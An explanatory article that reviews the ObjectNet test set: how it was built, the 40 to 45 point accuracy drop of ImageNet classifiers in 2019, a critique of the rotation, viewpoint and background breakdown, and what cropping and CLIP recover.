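# How much of the ObjectNet accuracy drop have large pretrained vision models recovered?

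## What is ObjectNet, and how large was the original drop?

ObjectNet is a test set of 50,000 photographs of household objects, many of them tipped over, seen from odd angles or standing in the wrong room. Researchers at MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab released it in 2019 to test how well computer vision models recognise ordinary objects outside the tidy photographs they usually train on. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, in *ObjectNet* (2019), ran six well-known models on it. All six scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on the same object classes in ImageNet, the dataset they were trained on. Larger models have since recovered a good part of that drop, though how much depends on how each paper scores the test.

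### Classification, ImageNet and pretraining

An image classification model gives a photograph a score for every class on a fixed list ("teapot", "banana", "safety pin"), and its answer is the class with the highest score. The scores come from a network with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes these numbers gradually until the network gives the right label for most of a large set of labelled examples.

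For most of the 2010s, ImageNet was the standard set of examples. The full collection has more than 14 million images, but the name usually means the 1,000-class portion used in a yearly competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the size of that portion as 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The photographs came from Flickr and other search engines. Each has exactly one label, which paid crowdworkers checked against the image.

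That last detail is why there are two accuracy scores. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the model's first answer matches the label. This can be harsh, because if a photograph of a desk is labeled "computer mouse", a model that answers "keyboard" gets no credit, even when a keyboard is in plain view. Top-5 accuracy gives credit if the label is among the model's five highest-scoring classes. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, points out that this score also has faults. All five answers may name objects in the picture and still miss the label. And where ImageNet has near-duplicate classes, the task becomes trivial, since a model can list all five kinds of turtle and be sure to include the right one.

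The competition's winning top-5 error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when a network called AlexNet won, and to 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification contest, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). A human annotator who had practised on the validation images had a top-5 error rate of 5.1% on a sample of 1,500 test images. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported 4.94% and claimed the first published result better than the human one, but warned that this did not mean machines had overtaken people at recognising objects in general.

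These models mattered beyond the competition because of pretraining, which means training a model on one large dataset and then reusing its parameters for other tasks. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) described pretraining on hand-labelled datasets such as ImageNet as still standard practice in computer vision. If a network had learned misleading patterns from ImageNet's photographs, any model built on it was liable to inherit them.

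### How the makers built ObjectNet

Barbu and colleagues suspected such habits. People post photographs that they want others to see, so chairs on Flickr mostly stand upright, face the camera and have a dining room behind them. A model can then score well by recognising the room or the usual pose, even if it has learned little about what a chair looks like. Experimental scientists randomise whatever might confound a result. ObjectNet likewise randomises the rotation of the object, the viewpoint of the camera and the room in the background, which are called its controls.

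The team began with a list of 420 common household objects. They removed 55 classes because the objects were hard to move (beds), unsafe to handle (fire alarms), or had names that people interpret differently (armbands). They removed another 52, including golf clubs, because they were too rare in people's homes, which left 313 classes.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then photographed objects in their own homes with their phones. An app offered each worker ten objects to choose from, showing the less-photographed classes more often to keep the numbers even. It described the chosen object in one to four words, without a picture, to avoid steering workers towards a typical specimen. Forks and spoons came with a rough sketch because workers could not agree which way round they go. The app then showed the outline of a box with labelled faces, such as "front"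 and "top", turning from the object's normal pose to the assigned one. There were 50 possible rotations, spread evenly over a sphere. The worker took the object to the assigned room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), matched it to the outline on the phone's screen, and photographed it from above, from the side or at 45 degrees. Workers could match the target rotation to within about 20 degrees.

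The team collected 95,824 images from 5,982 workers, checked each one by hand, and kept 50,000, an average of about 160 per class. About 23% of the submissions were photographs of a screen, from workers who did not own the object and had found a picture of it. The team removed these partly because such pictures are very easy for models to classify. It also removed another 20% that came from places where many workers operate together and would have repeated the same backgrounds, and about 10% that showed the wrong room or something private such as a face. The checkers had instructions to reject other images only if they clearly broke the rules, so photographs that are hard for a person to make out stayed in.

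The randomisation is good but imperfect. A ladder is harder to balance on its corner than a mug, so the rotations in the photographs are less evenly distributed than those the app requested. The objects are all moderately sized indoor items, and some classes tend to appear in a hand or in one particular colour. The test is deliberately easy in other respects. Barbu and colleagues describe the objects as mostly centred and rarely hidden, with many backgrounds fairly free of clutter, though Borji disagrees about the clutter.

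### The training ban and the red border

Most datasets have a training set and a test set, which resemble each other because the same people collected them in the same way. ObjectNet has only a test set, and its licence forbids adjusting the parameters of any model on its images for any reason. Barbu and colleagues made one exception, an experiment in which they retrained part of a model on ObjectNet images. This improved accuracy less than such retraining usually does.

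A second precaution guards against accidental training on the test images. Training sets collected from the web are so large that test images can slip in unnoticed, as had already happened between ImageNet and a well-known dataset of bird photographs. Every ObjectNet image therefore has a thin red border, which testers must remove before they show the image to a model. Anyone who posts an ObjectNet image online must leave the border on, so that people assembling a training set can spot the image and trace it with a reverse image search. The official description gives the border's width as one pixel. According to the notes on Hugging Face's *ObjectNet* page, it is two pixels wide in the original files, so a tester who removes only one leaves a red frame around every image.

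The border keeps test images out of a training set only if the people building the set check for it. This was a small concern in 2019, when the tested models were trained only on ImageNet, but it is a larger one for models trained on hundreds of millions of web images.

### The 2019 result

The six models were AlexNet (2012), VGG-19 (2014), ResNet-152 (2016), Inception-v4 (2017), and NASNet-A and PNASNet-5L (both 2018), each among the top performers of its year. Barbu and colleagues call them "object detectors", but they are classifiers, and that term normally refers to systems that also locate objects.

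The original test covered only the 113 of ObjectNet's 313 classes that also exist in ImageNet, because an ImageNet classifier can only choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Borji counted 18,574 images in these 113 classes, a little over a third of the dataset, which is enough to keep sampling error below one point. The drop was measured against the models' accuracy on the matching ImageNet classes, which are slightly harder than the average ImageNet class, rather than their better-known accuracy on all 1,000.

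On these terms, both top-1 and top-5 accuracy fell by 40 to 45 percentage points. The published figure is "40-45%", but MIT News' *This object-recognition dataset stumped the world's best computer vision models* makes clear that this means percentage points. The share of correct answers lost is larger. ResNet-152 reached 29% top-1 on ObjectNet, so it must have scored roughly 69 to 74% on the matching ImageNet classes and lost about three in five of its correct answers.

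Barbu and colleagues print only one of the six ObjectNet scores, ResNet-152's 29%, and show the rest as points on a chart. The others can be estimated from the models' ImageNet accuracy. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) lists top-1 accuracy on all 1,000 classes as 56.5% for AlexNet and 82.8% for PNASNet-5L. Subtracting the drop of 40 to 45 points gives roughly 12 to 17% for AlexNet and 38 to 43% for PNASNet-5L on ObjectNet. Both ranges are probably a few points too high, because the classes ObjectNet shares with ImageNet are harder than average. MIT News describes a fall from a high of 97% to between 50 and 55%, which must be top-5 accuracy, since none of the six models came near 97% top-1 on ImageNet.

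Accuracy also varied widely by class. ResNet-152 correctly classified 60 to 80% of the plungers, safety pins and drills, but fewer than 5% of the French presses, pitchers and plates.

The gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet accuracy barely changed as models improved. Over the six years from AlexNet to PNASNet-5L, ImageNet top-1 accuracy rose by about 26 points, and ObjectNet accuracy rose roughly in step. Barbu and colleagues attributed the gap to ObjectNet's controls, and supported this by breaking accuracy down by rotation, viewpoint and room.

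### How well do people do?

Human accuracy matters here because a 45-point drop would mean little if the photographs were unrecognisable. Barbu and colleagues put it at around 95%, after asking seven annotators which objects were present in a scene. They call the result preliminary and do not report how many images the annotators saw. The images that people consistently got wrong showed either unusual examples of an object or viewpoints from which its shape nearly disappears.

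The human task also differed from the models' task, as Borji (2020) objected in *ObjectNet Dataset*. A person listing what is in a room can mention the lamp, the desk and the stapler, and presumably gets the image right if the label is on that list, while a model scored by top-1 accuracy gives only one answer. The 95% is therefore decent evidence that most of the photographs are recognisable, but it is shaky as an exact ceiling for top-1 accuracy. Nothing in the 2019 work supports treating 29% and 95% as directly comparable.

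### What the makers expected to happen next

Barbu and colleagues wrote that more training data helps, but that the benefits eventually saturate. They cited earlier evidence that accuracy grows only with the logarithm of dataset size, so each tenfold increase in data gives about the same small gain. They suggested that the next big improvement might come from larger changes to model architecture that deal directly with viewpoint, rotation and background. Boris Katz, one of the team, explained the intuition to MIT News: "You can't view an object from every angle and in every context."

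It was a reasonable guess, but the six-model test gave it less support than it might seem to. All six models had trained on ImageNet, so the test compared architectures while the data stayed nearly constant. It showed that six years of new architectures had not changed the gap, but not what would happen with a few hundred times more data or a different kind of data.

### Zero-shot classification

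The best-known attempt to find out was CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It learned from 400 million images paired with text from the web, and it has no fixed list of 1,000 outputs.

CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which each turn their input into a vector, a long list of numbers. Radford and colleagues trained them on batches of 32,768 images with their captions. Each batch allows 32,768², or just over a billion, image-caption pairings, of which only 32,768 are genuine. Training adjusts both encoders so that the vectors of genuine pairs point in similar directions and those of mismatched pairs do not. This method is called contrastive image-text pretraining.

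To classify a new photograph, the image encoder first turns it into a vector u. The tester then writes one sentence for each candidate class, by default "A photo of a {label}.", with the class name in the gap, and the text encoder turns the sentence for class k into a vector v_k. The last step compares u with every v_k by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, and converts the results into probabilities:

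p(k) = exp(cos(u, v_k) / τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(u, v_j) / τ)

The model predicts the class with the highest probability. The number τ, learned in training, controls how strongly the probabilities favour that class, but never changes which class has the highest probability.

The procedure is called zero-shot because the model gets no labelled examples of the test's classes. It has surely seen such objects in training, though, since 400 million web images must include many chairs with "chair" in the caption. The tester writes one sentence per class, so the same model can be tested on the 113 classes ObjectNet shares with ImageNet or on all 313, including the 200 that ImageNet lacks. A shorter list also gives the model fewer wrong answers to choose from.

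The wording of the sentences also affects accuracy. ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, so the word "crane" alone is ambiguous. Putting class names into the default sentence raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points over using the names alone, and averaging the text vectors of 80 different phrasings added another 3.5 points, without any change to the model.

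## Did rotation, viewpoint and background cause the drop?

Barbu and colleagues attributed the drop to ObjectNet's controls for rotation, viewpoint and background. They are probably partly right, since other experiments have found that classifiers fail on familiar objects in strange poses. But it is unclear how much of the drop the controls explain, because the main measurement would have shown a gap between good and bad settings even if the settings made no difference.

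### The case for the controls

Barbu and colleagues tested one model, ResNet-152, on the 113 classes shared with ImageNet. For each class, they computed top-1 accuracy in each of the four rooms and sorted the rooms from best to worst. They then averaged across classes at each rank, so that one figure covered every class's best room, another its second best, and so on. They did the same for viewpoints and rotations. They argued that the sorted figures would be fairly level if these properties didn't affect the model's accuracy. The gap between the best and worst settings was 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint.

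Sorting within each class matters because a kitchen presumably helps a model recognise a plate but not a plunger. Comparing all kitchen photographs with all washroom photographs would let such effects cancel out.

Their second piece of evidence is more important. They wrote that accuracy is "mostly restored" to the level seen on ImageNet if one keeps only the better-performing settings. In the peer reviews published by the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2019), one reviewer singled out this result because it seemed to rule out other causes, such as lighting. Barbu and colleagues made a stronger claim in their published reply, saying that accuracy "reached that of humans" on a subset of images with ImageNet's biases.

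The breakdown only compares ObjectNet photographs with one another, so it cannot show the effect of anything they all share, such as being taken with phone cameras. But the reviewer is right that if accuracy in the best ObjectNet settings really does match ImageNet accuracy, those shared properties cannot matter much.

### How much of the gap is chance?

Sorting rooms by accuracy within each class makes some rooms look easier than others, even if all are equally hard. Likewise, four identical coins tossed 41 times each will give different numbers of heads by chance, so sorting them by result will make one look best and another worst. Averaging over 113 classes does not remove this effect, because each class has its own room that scored highest by chance.

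The size of this effect is easy to estimate, though the figures below are a rough calculation and not a published result. Borji counted an average of 164 images per class, which makes about 41 per room. Suppose that the room has no effect, that the images split evenly between rooms, and that the model has an independent 29% chance of getting each one right. The measured accuracy for one room then has a standard deviation of

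√(0.29 × 0.71 / 41) ≈ 0.071, or about 7 points.

The gap between the highest and lowest of four such figures averages 2.06 standard deviations, or nearly 15 points. That is a little too high, because accuracy can't vary much between rooms for classes where the model gets under 5% right. Allowing for this brings the estimate down to about 13 points. The expected gap is smaller for viewpoint, because there are only three viewpoints to compare and each has more images.

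| Control | Settings | Images per setting in an average class | Gap expected from chance alone | Gap reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 4 | 41 | 13 to 15 points | 15 points |
| Viewpoint | 3 | 55 | 9 to 10 points | 15 points |
| Rotation | 50 | 3 | over 50 points | 20 points |

Chance could therefore account for nearly all of the background gap, but not easily for all of the viewpoint gap. The squares of the chance and real effects roughly add up, so a true viewpoint gap of 11 or 12 points would be expected to produce a reported gap of 15. The same calculation for background gives a true gap of zero to about 7 points. These estimates are even less certain because the reported gaps look rounded to the nearest five. An uneven split of images would also raise the share due to chance, and the classes differ greatly in size. The smallest has 55 images, or about 14 per room.

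The rotation figure is the hardest to interpret. With 50 rotations and about three images for each, luck alone would make one rotation in nearly every class score very high and another score zero, so the gap should have been far above 20 points. Barbu and colleagues must have grouped the rotations or calculated the gap some other way, but they do not say how. If they used six groups, chance alone would produce a gap of about 20 points. They do warn that some rotations are missing for some classes and that the lower-ranked ones contain few images.

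The controls may still have had an effect. Shuffling the room labels at random within each class and repeating the sorting would show how large a gap arises by chance, and so how much of each gap is real. Barbu and colleagues report no such check.

### Did the better settings restore the lost accuracy?

The three gaps add up to 50 points, but each measures the distance from the worst setting to the best, while ResNet-152's 29% is an average over all settings. If that average lies about halfway up each gap, choosing the best setting of all three controls would recover about 25 points of the 40 to 45 point drop. That would bring the model to roughly 54%, compared with 69 to 74% on the matching ImageNet classes. So even if the published gaps are entirely real, they are too small to support "mostly restored", unless bad settings are much worse in combination than separately.

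Selection could account for the rest of the gap. Four rooms and three viewpoints make 12 combinations, with about 14 images each in an average class. Even if room and viewpoint had no true effect, choosing the best combination for each class would raise measured accuracy from 29% to between 46% and 49%. Adding the 50 rotations makes 600 combinations for 164 images, so choosing the successful settings is almost the same as choosing the images the model got right.

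Whether this happened depends on how Barbu and colleagues chose the images, and their two accounts differ. In the paper they describe choosing the settings with better accuracy, but in the reply they describe choosing images with the same biases as ImageNet. The second method would be a much better test, since one could pick upright chairs in living rooms without looking at the scores. They don't report the number of images or the resulting accuracy in either account. The phrase "reached that of humans" presumably refers to top-5 accuracy, as ResNet-152 does not come near 95% top-1 even on ImageNet.

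### The fine-tuning test

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a pretrained model on examples from a new task. Barbu and colleagues ban training on ObjectNet, but they fine-tuned a model on it themselves to show that the difficulty came from the controls rather than some quirk of the photographs. A model should be able to learn such a quirk easily from a few examples. They retrained ResNet-152's last layer, which turns the network's internal description of an image into a score for each class.

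On the classes shared with ImageNet, top-1 accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with 8 training images per class, 45% with 16, and 50% with 64, which took half the dataset. On all 313 classes, the same numbers of images gave 23%, 28% and 31%. The full set has no starting figure because 200 of its classes are not in ImageNet. An earlier survey of 11 other datasets had found an average gain of about 37 points from 8 images per class. In their reply to reviewers, Barbu and colleagues put the gain on ObjectNet at about 2 points for each doubling of the training data, and concluded that "data alone will not fix these problems".

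The result shows that a model can't overcome ObjectNet's difficulty by picking up a superficial habit from a handful of pictures. It is much weaker evidence about whether rotation, viewpoint and background caused the drop. Retraining the last layer changes how the model weighs the features it extracts from an image, but not the features themselves. If those features represent an upside-down mug poorly, training on 64 more pictures of mugs will not fix them. The same is true for a blurred mug, an unusual mug or a mug in a crowded sink, so we would expect a small gain whether the drop came from the controls or from these other factors.

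The comparison with other datasets is also weak. The survey's gains appear to start from models that had seen one image per class, which usually have low accuracy, while ObjectNet's 10-point gain starts from a classifier trained on over a thousand ImageNet images of each shared class. A more informative experiment would train on some rotations and rooms and test on others. If the controls caused the drop, accuracy should recover in the familiar settings and stay low in the unfamiliar ones.

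### What happens when only the pose changes?

Computer-generated images give better evidence that pose matters, because a researcher can rotate an object without changing anything else. *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018) rendered 30 familiar objects, such as a fire truck, in many poses under three lighting setups. The median accuracy was about 3%. Changing the lighting shifted accuracy for a typical object by at most about 2 points, but accuracy was already so low that bad lighting could not have reduced it much. Barbu and colleagues told their reviewers that rendered images are generally easy for models even without the usual biases, which is hard to reconcile with a median accuracy of 3%.

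*Objaverse* (2022), which introduced a large collection of 3D models, provided a second test by rendering objects from 12 random orientations against a plain background. A classifier recognised an object in at least one of the 12 views far more often than in a single random view. Since all 12 images show the same object, a model that ignored orientation would get all of them right or all of them wrong, so the difference must come from orientation. But the best of 12 tries will beat a single try whichever views are easier, so the result doesn't show that the unusual views were the hard ones.

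*Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) separated pose from background. It placed the same object against two natural photographs and a plain grey field, rotating the object around one axis at a time. In another set of images, it kept the object still and rotated the background. ObjectNet's workers could not do this, because each of their photographs shows a particular person's object in a particular room.

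These experiments make it very plausible that rotation lowered accuracy on ObjectNet. They don't show by how many points, because a rendered image of a truck in midair is very different from a photo of a teapot lying on a bed.

### What else differs from ImageNet?

ObjectNet and ImageNet differ in several ways that nobody randomised, including image quality. Barbu and colleagues note that cheap phone cameras in poor indoor light easily produce unrecognisable pictures, although workers had to confirm that each image was not too blurry.

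The objects are different too, since workers photographed whatever they owned, typical or not. Barbu and colleagues acknowledge that models also fail on objects that look normal to people but are relatively unlikely.

Clutter may also contribute to the drop, because ObjectNet photographs often include several objects, while ImageNet photographs usually show one close up. Borji argued that this difference alone might explain the drop, and cropping objects out of their scenes does recover part of the accuracy. His results for individual classes also suggest that clutter matters. Safety pins were the easiest class for almost every model he tested, and their photographs typically show a single pin in someone's hand, at about the same distance from the camera. Yet the app asked for random rooms and viewpoints for safety pins, as it did for every other class, so the controls by themselves do not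 explain why safety pins are so easy. A safety pin may have fewer ways to look unusual than a chair does.

Some of these differences vary with the controls. One reviewer pointed out that workers had to hold some objects to get the required rotation, so a rotation can bring a hand into the picture. Washrooms and living rooms probably differ in lighting as well as furniture. Random assignment lets researchers estimate the effect of telling someone to photograph a mug in the washroom, including everything that changes with the room.

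Labels on other datasets suggest further causes. For *ImageNet-X* (2022), people marked how ImageNet photographs differ from typical pictures of their class, using 16 factors that include pose and background. Models' mistakes were most strongly associated with differences in texture, subcategory (such as the breed of a dog) and occlusion, where something hides part of the object. ImageNet contains few objects in truly odd poses, so this is little evidence about cases such as chairs on their backs. Barbu and colleagues did not control occlusion in ObjectNet, and in a December 2019 interview they gave it as their first example of what to control next.

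It seems unlikely that ObjectNet's objects are simply harder to recognise. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) flashed cropped images from both datasets at volunteers for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds. People found the two sets about equally hard, but ResNet-152 did worse on ObjectNet. On the images that people recognised fastest, it scored 93.8% for ImageNet and 85.5% for ObjectNet, and on those that took people longest, it scored 72.7% and 30.7%. The ImageNet scores may be inflated, because the team had fine-tuned the model partly on images from ImageNet's validation set, which also supplied the test images. Cropping had removed most of the clutter, so the most likely causes of the remaining gap are rotation, viewpoint, unusual specimens and image quality.

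### Can anyone repeat the breakdown?

Repeating it requires the rotation, viewpoint and room of each photograph. Barbu and colleagues wrote in 2019 that every image carries these labels and that "additional per-image annotations" are available on the project's website, but it is unclear whether those annotations include the three labels. The Hugging Face copy of their dataset comes with class labels and lists of matching ImageNet classes, and its description doesn't mention labels for rotation, viewpoint or room. Borji's public code, *ObjectNet Reanalysis and Annotations* (2020), adds boxes around the objects and files for matching class names, but nothing on rotation, viewpoint or room. *Growing ObjectNet* (Mayo, Lu and colleagues, 2022) gives the address of the data but doesn't mention the labels.

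No one appears to have published a repeat of the breakdown for ResNet-152 or any other model trained on ImageNet. The later papers from the ObjectNet group sort images by how long people need to recognise them, and *ImageNet-X* covers ImageNet's own photographs. The missing labels need not prevent a repeat, though. Borji drew boxes on every image in the shared classes, and labelling each image's room and rough camera angle would take similar effort. Rotation would be harder to judge by eye.

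## How much accuracy returns when the object is cropped out of its scene?

Borji drew those boxes because he suspected that the models failed when they had to pick one object out of many, as ObjectNet photographs often show a whole corner of a room. Cropping each photograph to the labelled object raised accuracy 10 to 15 points above the 2019 figures, recovering about a quarter to a third of the original drop. Another team used the same boxes with different models and gained only 4 to 7 points. Most of the drop remains in both cases, and some of the gain is probably unrelated to clutter.

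### Are the photographs really cluttered?

Borji argued that Barbu and colleagues had confused naming a single object with object detection, which means finding and naming all the objects in a scene. He thought ObjectNet's photographs look more like the scenes in detection datasets, so an ImageNet classifier might do badly on them even if it had no trouble with odd poses.

Barbu and colleagues considered ObjectNet's photographs mostly centred and fairly uncluttered, but had not measured this. In his 2020 preprint, Borji wrote that ObjectNet appears more cluttered, but that he had not quantified this because the images have no labels for the other objects.

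Later measurements by Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) in *ImageNet-Hard* give each side a little support. They tested ResNet-50 on crops from nine positions in every image. On ObjectNet, accuracy was highest for the centre crop and about 23 points lower for the worst position, compared with a gap of 1 to 5 points on ImageNet. So ObjectNet's objects do tend to be in the middle of the image.

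They also ran an automatic detector with a vocabulary of 1,203 object names over ObjectNet and ImageNet images of the same classes. It found more objects in ObjectNet, but the p-values, which measure how easily chance could produce such a difference, were 0.018 and 0.037 at the two settings they tried. With thousands of images in each set, a large difference would have produced far smaller p-values, so ObjectNet is probably only slightly more cluttered by this count. The detector may have missed objects in ObjectNet, though.

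ImageNet is also less tidy than the objection assumes. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to relabel its validation images for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, and found that 33.3% have more than one valid label. That figure includes some images of a single object that fits two classes, such as a wool cardigan, but it doesn't count objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

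### What Borji's crops recovered

Borji drew one box on each of the 18,574 images in the shared classes, around the object named in the label. If several objects of that class stood together, like chairs around a table, he tried to include them all. He ran six ImageNet-trained classifiers on the crops: AlexNet, VGG-19, GoogLeNet, ResNet-152, Inception-v3 and MNASNet. Barbu and colleagues had also tested AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, so he could plot his results for those three over their chart.

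Accuracy on the crops was 10 to 15 points higher than the published results for full images. A gain of that size would raise ResNet-152 from 29% to roughly 39 to 44%, still 25 to 35 points below its accuracy on the matching ImageNet classes.

When Borji ran both the full images and the crops through his own code, the gain was much larger, 20 to 30 points. The crops were the same, so the difference comes from the full images, which scored lower in his code than in the 2019 paper. He couldn't find out why because the original code was unavailable. He suspected that Barbu and colleagues had used test-time augmentation (combining a model's answers for several altered copies of an image) or had prepared the images differently in some other way.

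The gain of 20 to 30 points from cropping probably includes some accuracy that Borji's processing of full images had lost, because other teams' full-image scores for ImageNet-trained networks are close to the published ones or above them. A comparison within one codebase is normally fairer because only the input changes, but it is less reliable here.

His conclusion that at least 15 points of the drop remain unexplained is based on the most favourable case, in which cropping adds 30 points to the best 2019 results and reduces a 45-point drop to 15. But he measured that 30-point gain from his own low starting scores, so adding it to the higher published scores overstates the recovery. Measured against the published scores, the gain from cropping leaves 25 to 35 points unexplained. He was right that ObjectNet remains hard after cropping, but he underestimated the remaining drop.

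### A second test with the same boxes

A version of *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) revised after Borji's preprint provides an independent check. It covers five sizes of ResNet, each trained separately on three datasets: ImageNet, a larger version of ImageNet with 14.2 million images, and JFT, with 300 million images. Each model classified the central square of each photograph and then Borji's crops.

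Cropping raised top-1 accuracy by 4.3 to 6.9 points for 14 of the 15 models. The largest ImageNet-trained model went from 36.0% to 41.6%, and the largest JFT-trained one from 58.7% to 63.8%. The fifteenth model's apparent 5.5-point loss looks like a copying error, because its full-image scores are identical to those of a bigger model.

Cropping raised the accuracy of the models trained only on ImageNet by 4.3 to 5.6 points, or about a tenth to a seventh of the original drop. Borji had predicted a larger gain than his 10 to 15 points with better code. These models scored slightly above ResNet-152's published 29% on full images, so weak baselines can't explain why they gained less.

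Image resolution might affect how much cropping helps. The BiT models received full photographs as squares 480 pixels wide, while classifiers like AlexNet and ResNet-152 usually take squares 224 pixels wide. A mug that fills a tenth of the picture's area is about 150 pixels across in the larger square and 70 in the smaller one. Cropping and resizing enlarges the mug for both, but this should matter more to a model that had only 70 pixels. If this is right, part of Borji's gain came from enlarging the object, and a model with higher-resolution input would gain less from cropping.

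### What else does a box change?

A hand-drawn box shows the model where the object is and which object the label refers to, information it would not normally have. Top-1 accuracy gives no credit for naming another object in the picture, so part of the gain comes from correcting a fault in the scoring rather than in the model.

The gain from cropping is better treated as a rough upper limit on the accuracy lost to clutter. Cropping helps in at least three ways: it removes distracting objects, enlarges the right one, and hints at which object the tester wants named. The limit is only rough because cropping also removes surroundings that can help. A blurry white shape is easier to identify as a plate when there's a fork next to it.

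Borji's results for bananas show how hard it is to separate the effect of removing clutter from that of enlarging the object. Accuracy on bananas rose from 26.88% on full images to 70.3% on crops, which made them the second-easiest class. But Borji likened the banana photographs to those of safety pins, which typically show a single object in someone's hand. If there was little clutter to remove, most of the 43-point gain must have come from something else, probably enlarging the banana.

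*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) tried to correct for the enlargement that cropping causes. It applied hand-drawn crops to ImageNet-A, photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. For one network, it reduced the input from 600 pixels to 400 after cropping to keep object sizes more comparable. Hand-cropping raised the accuracy of one of the strongest models from 44.73% to 59.63%. Similar corrections for ObjectNet would show how much of the gain is due to size alone.

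A tight crop also removes most of the randomly assigned room, which is one of ObjectNet's controls. Some of the accuracy that cropping recovers might therefore have been lost because of the background rather than the other objects in the scene, so the crop gain can't simply be added to the background gap in the 2019 breakdown.

Another of Borji's experiments bears on whether clutter is the main problem. He took photographs of ten classes from COCO, a standard detection dataset, and fine-tuned a small ResNet on either full images or crops. Accuracy was 78% on crops and 66.9% on full images. Unfamiliar clutter can't explain the gap, because each version was tested on the kind of image it was trained on. Cutting out the object's exact outline gave 80.3%, but with only 300 test images the extra two points could be chance. Clutter, or object size, evidently matters even to a model trained on cluttered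 scenes.

The second experiment suggests instead that clutter did not cause most of the drop. In his preprint, Borji had suggested running object detectors on ObjectNet, since they are built for scenes with several objects. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (Borji, 2022) reports this test on 5,875 images from 29 classes that ObjectNet shares with COCO. It uses average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well a detector both finds and names objects. The detector EfficientDet scored 51.2 on COCO and 23.9 on ObjectNet, and DetectoRS fell from 49.1 to 20.3. If clutter caused most of the drop, the detectors should have done better than this.

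The size of that fall is hard to interpret, though, because Borji annotated only one object per image. Correctly detecting a chair behind the labelled mug would presumably have counted as an error.

### Should any object in the picture count?

Borji would have preferred to handle ambiguous labels with multi-label accuracy, which accepts any answer that matches an object in the picture and so works without cropping. But it requires a list of every object in each photograph, which ObjectNet lacked, so he reported top-1 and top-5 accuracy on the crops instead.

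He also saw a weakness in it, since a model that names the right objects but confuses their locations could beat one that locates objects precisely but misses a few. He proposed a different task, in which the tester marks the object with a box but leaves the rest of the scene visible, so that the model would know which object to name without losing the context.

Work on ImageNet suggests that multi-label scoring is harder to set up than it sounds. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to label every object in a picture, but some objects covered only a few dozen pixels, and the labels depended on how hard each person looked. So they had annotators label only the objects that stand out at first sight. With the new labels, accuracy rose by at most 1.2 points for ordinary classifiers and by 5 to 6 points for chatbots that can process images.

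ReaL, an earlier relabelling of ImageNet, had a larger effect. Taesiri and colleagues measured ResNet-50's accuracy at 75.75% with the original labels and 82.63% with ReaL. The two relabelling efforts used different rules for what counts as a valid label, and differences in these rules can evidently shift a score by several points.

More generous labels would raise ImageNet scores as well as ObjectNet scores, so they might not narrow the gap between the two. Volkov and colleagues also warn that multi-label scores can't be compared with the past decade's single-label results. To score models strictly, with one right answer per image, they test them on slightly expanded crops that each contain one annotated object, which is close to what Borji did with ObjectNet.

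### How good is the best possible crop?

Borji tested only models trained on ImageNet. Taesiri and colleagues included CLIP ViT-L/14, and they generated many crops automatically instead of drawing boxes. They resized each photograph to 36 scales and cut a 224-pixel square from nine positions at each scale, for a total of 324 crops. An image counted as correct if the model classified at least one crop correctly. They also reported results for the 36 most useful crops, chosen separately for each model and dataset by checking which ones led to correct answers.

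The table gives their top-1 accuracy on ObjectNet. The models apparently chose among the 113 shared classes, because the published baseline for 36 random guesses, 31.85%, is 36 divided by 113. The last row is a rough estimate of how often independent random guesses among 113 classes would include the right one.

| Model | One standard crop | Best of 36 | Best of 324 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 14.23% | 49.17% | 59.65% |
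| ResNet-50 | 36.18% | 69.60% | 76.83% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 66.32% | 89.59% | 93.13% |
| Random guessing | 0.9% | 27% | 94% |

CLIP's 93.13% means very little, even though it is close to the 95% that Barbu and colleagues reported for people, because random guessing would do about as well with 324 attempts at a 113-way choice. The models score no higher than that because they repeat their mistakes. A network that mistakes a tipped-over chair for a crutch will often do so at many scales.

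The figures for 36 crops are more informative because they are far above chance. Picking the best crop still requires knowing the right answer, so no real system could reach these figures this way, and they are best used to compare datasets. With one crop, the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scored about 40 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. With the best of 36, it scored 94.46% on ImageNet and the gap shrank to 25 points, still well over half its original size. CLIP's gap shrank from about 9 points to 5. The ImageNet scores cover all 1,000 classes, which makes lucky guesses rarer there, so if anything these comparisons understate the gaps.

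Taesiri and colleagues concluded that ImageNet-trained models need better features as well as better framing, and that CLIP is much more familiar with unusual poses and shapes because it was trained on web images. The first conclusion seems right and the second is plausible, but a test of crops can't show where CLIP's advantage came from.

### Can a model find the right crop by itself?

Cropping helps much less when the correct label isn't used to pick the crop. Averaging an ImageNet-trained transformer's predictions over all the zoomed-in versions of each image raised its ObjectNet accuracy from 30.89% to 33.92%, but the same procedure lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 2 points.

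Taesiri and colleagues did somewhat better by modifying MEMO, an earlier method that adjusts a classifier on each test image until it gives confident, consistent answers across 16 altered copies. With random zoomed-in crops as the copies, three versions of ResNet-50 gained 2 to 3 points on ObjectNet. The method never uses the labels, but it changes the model's parameters on ObjectNet images, which the dataset's licence appears to forbid.

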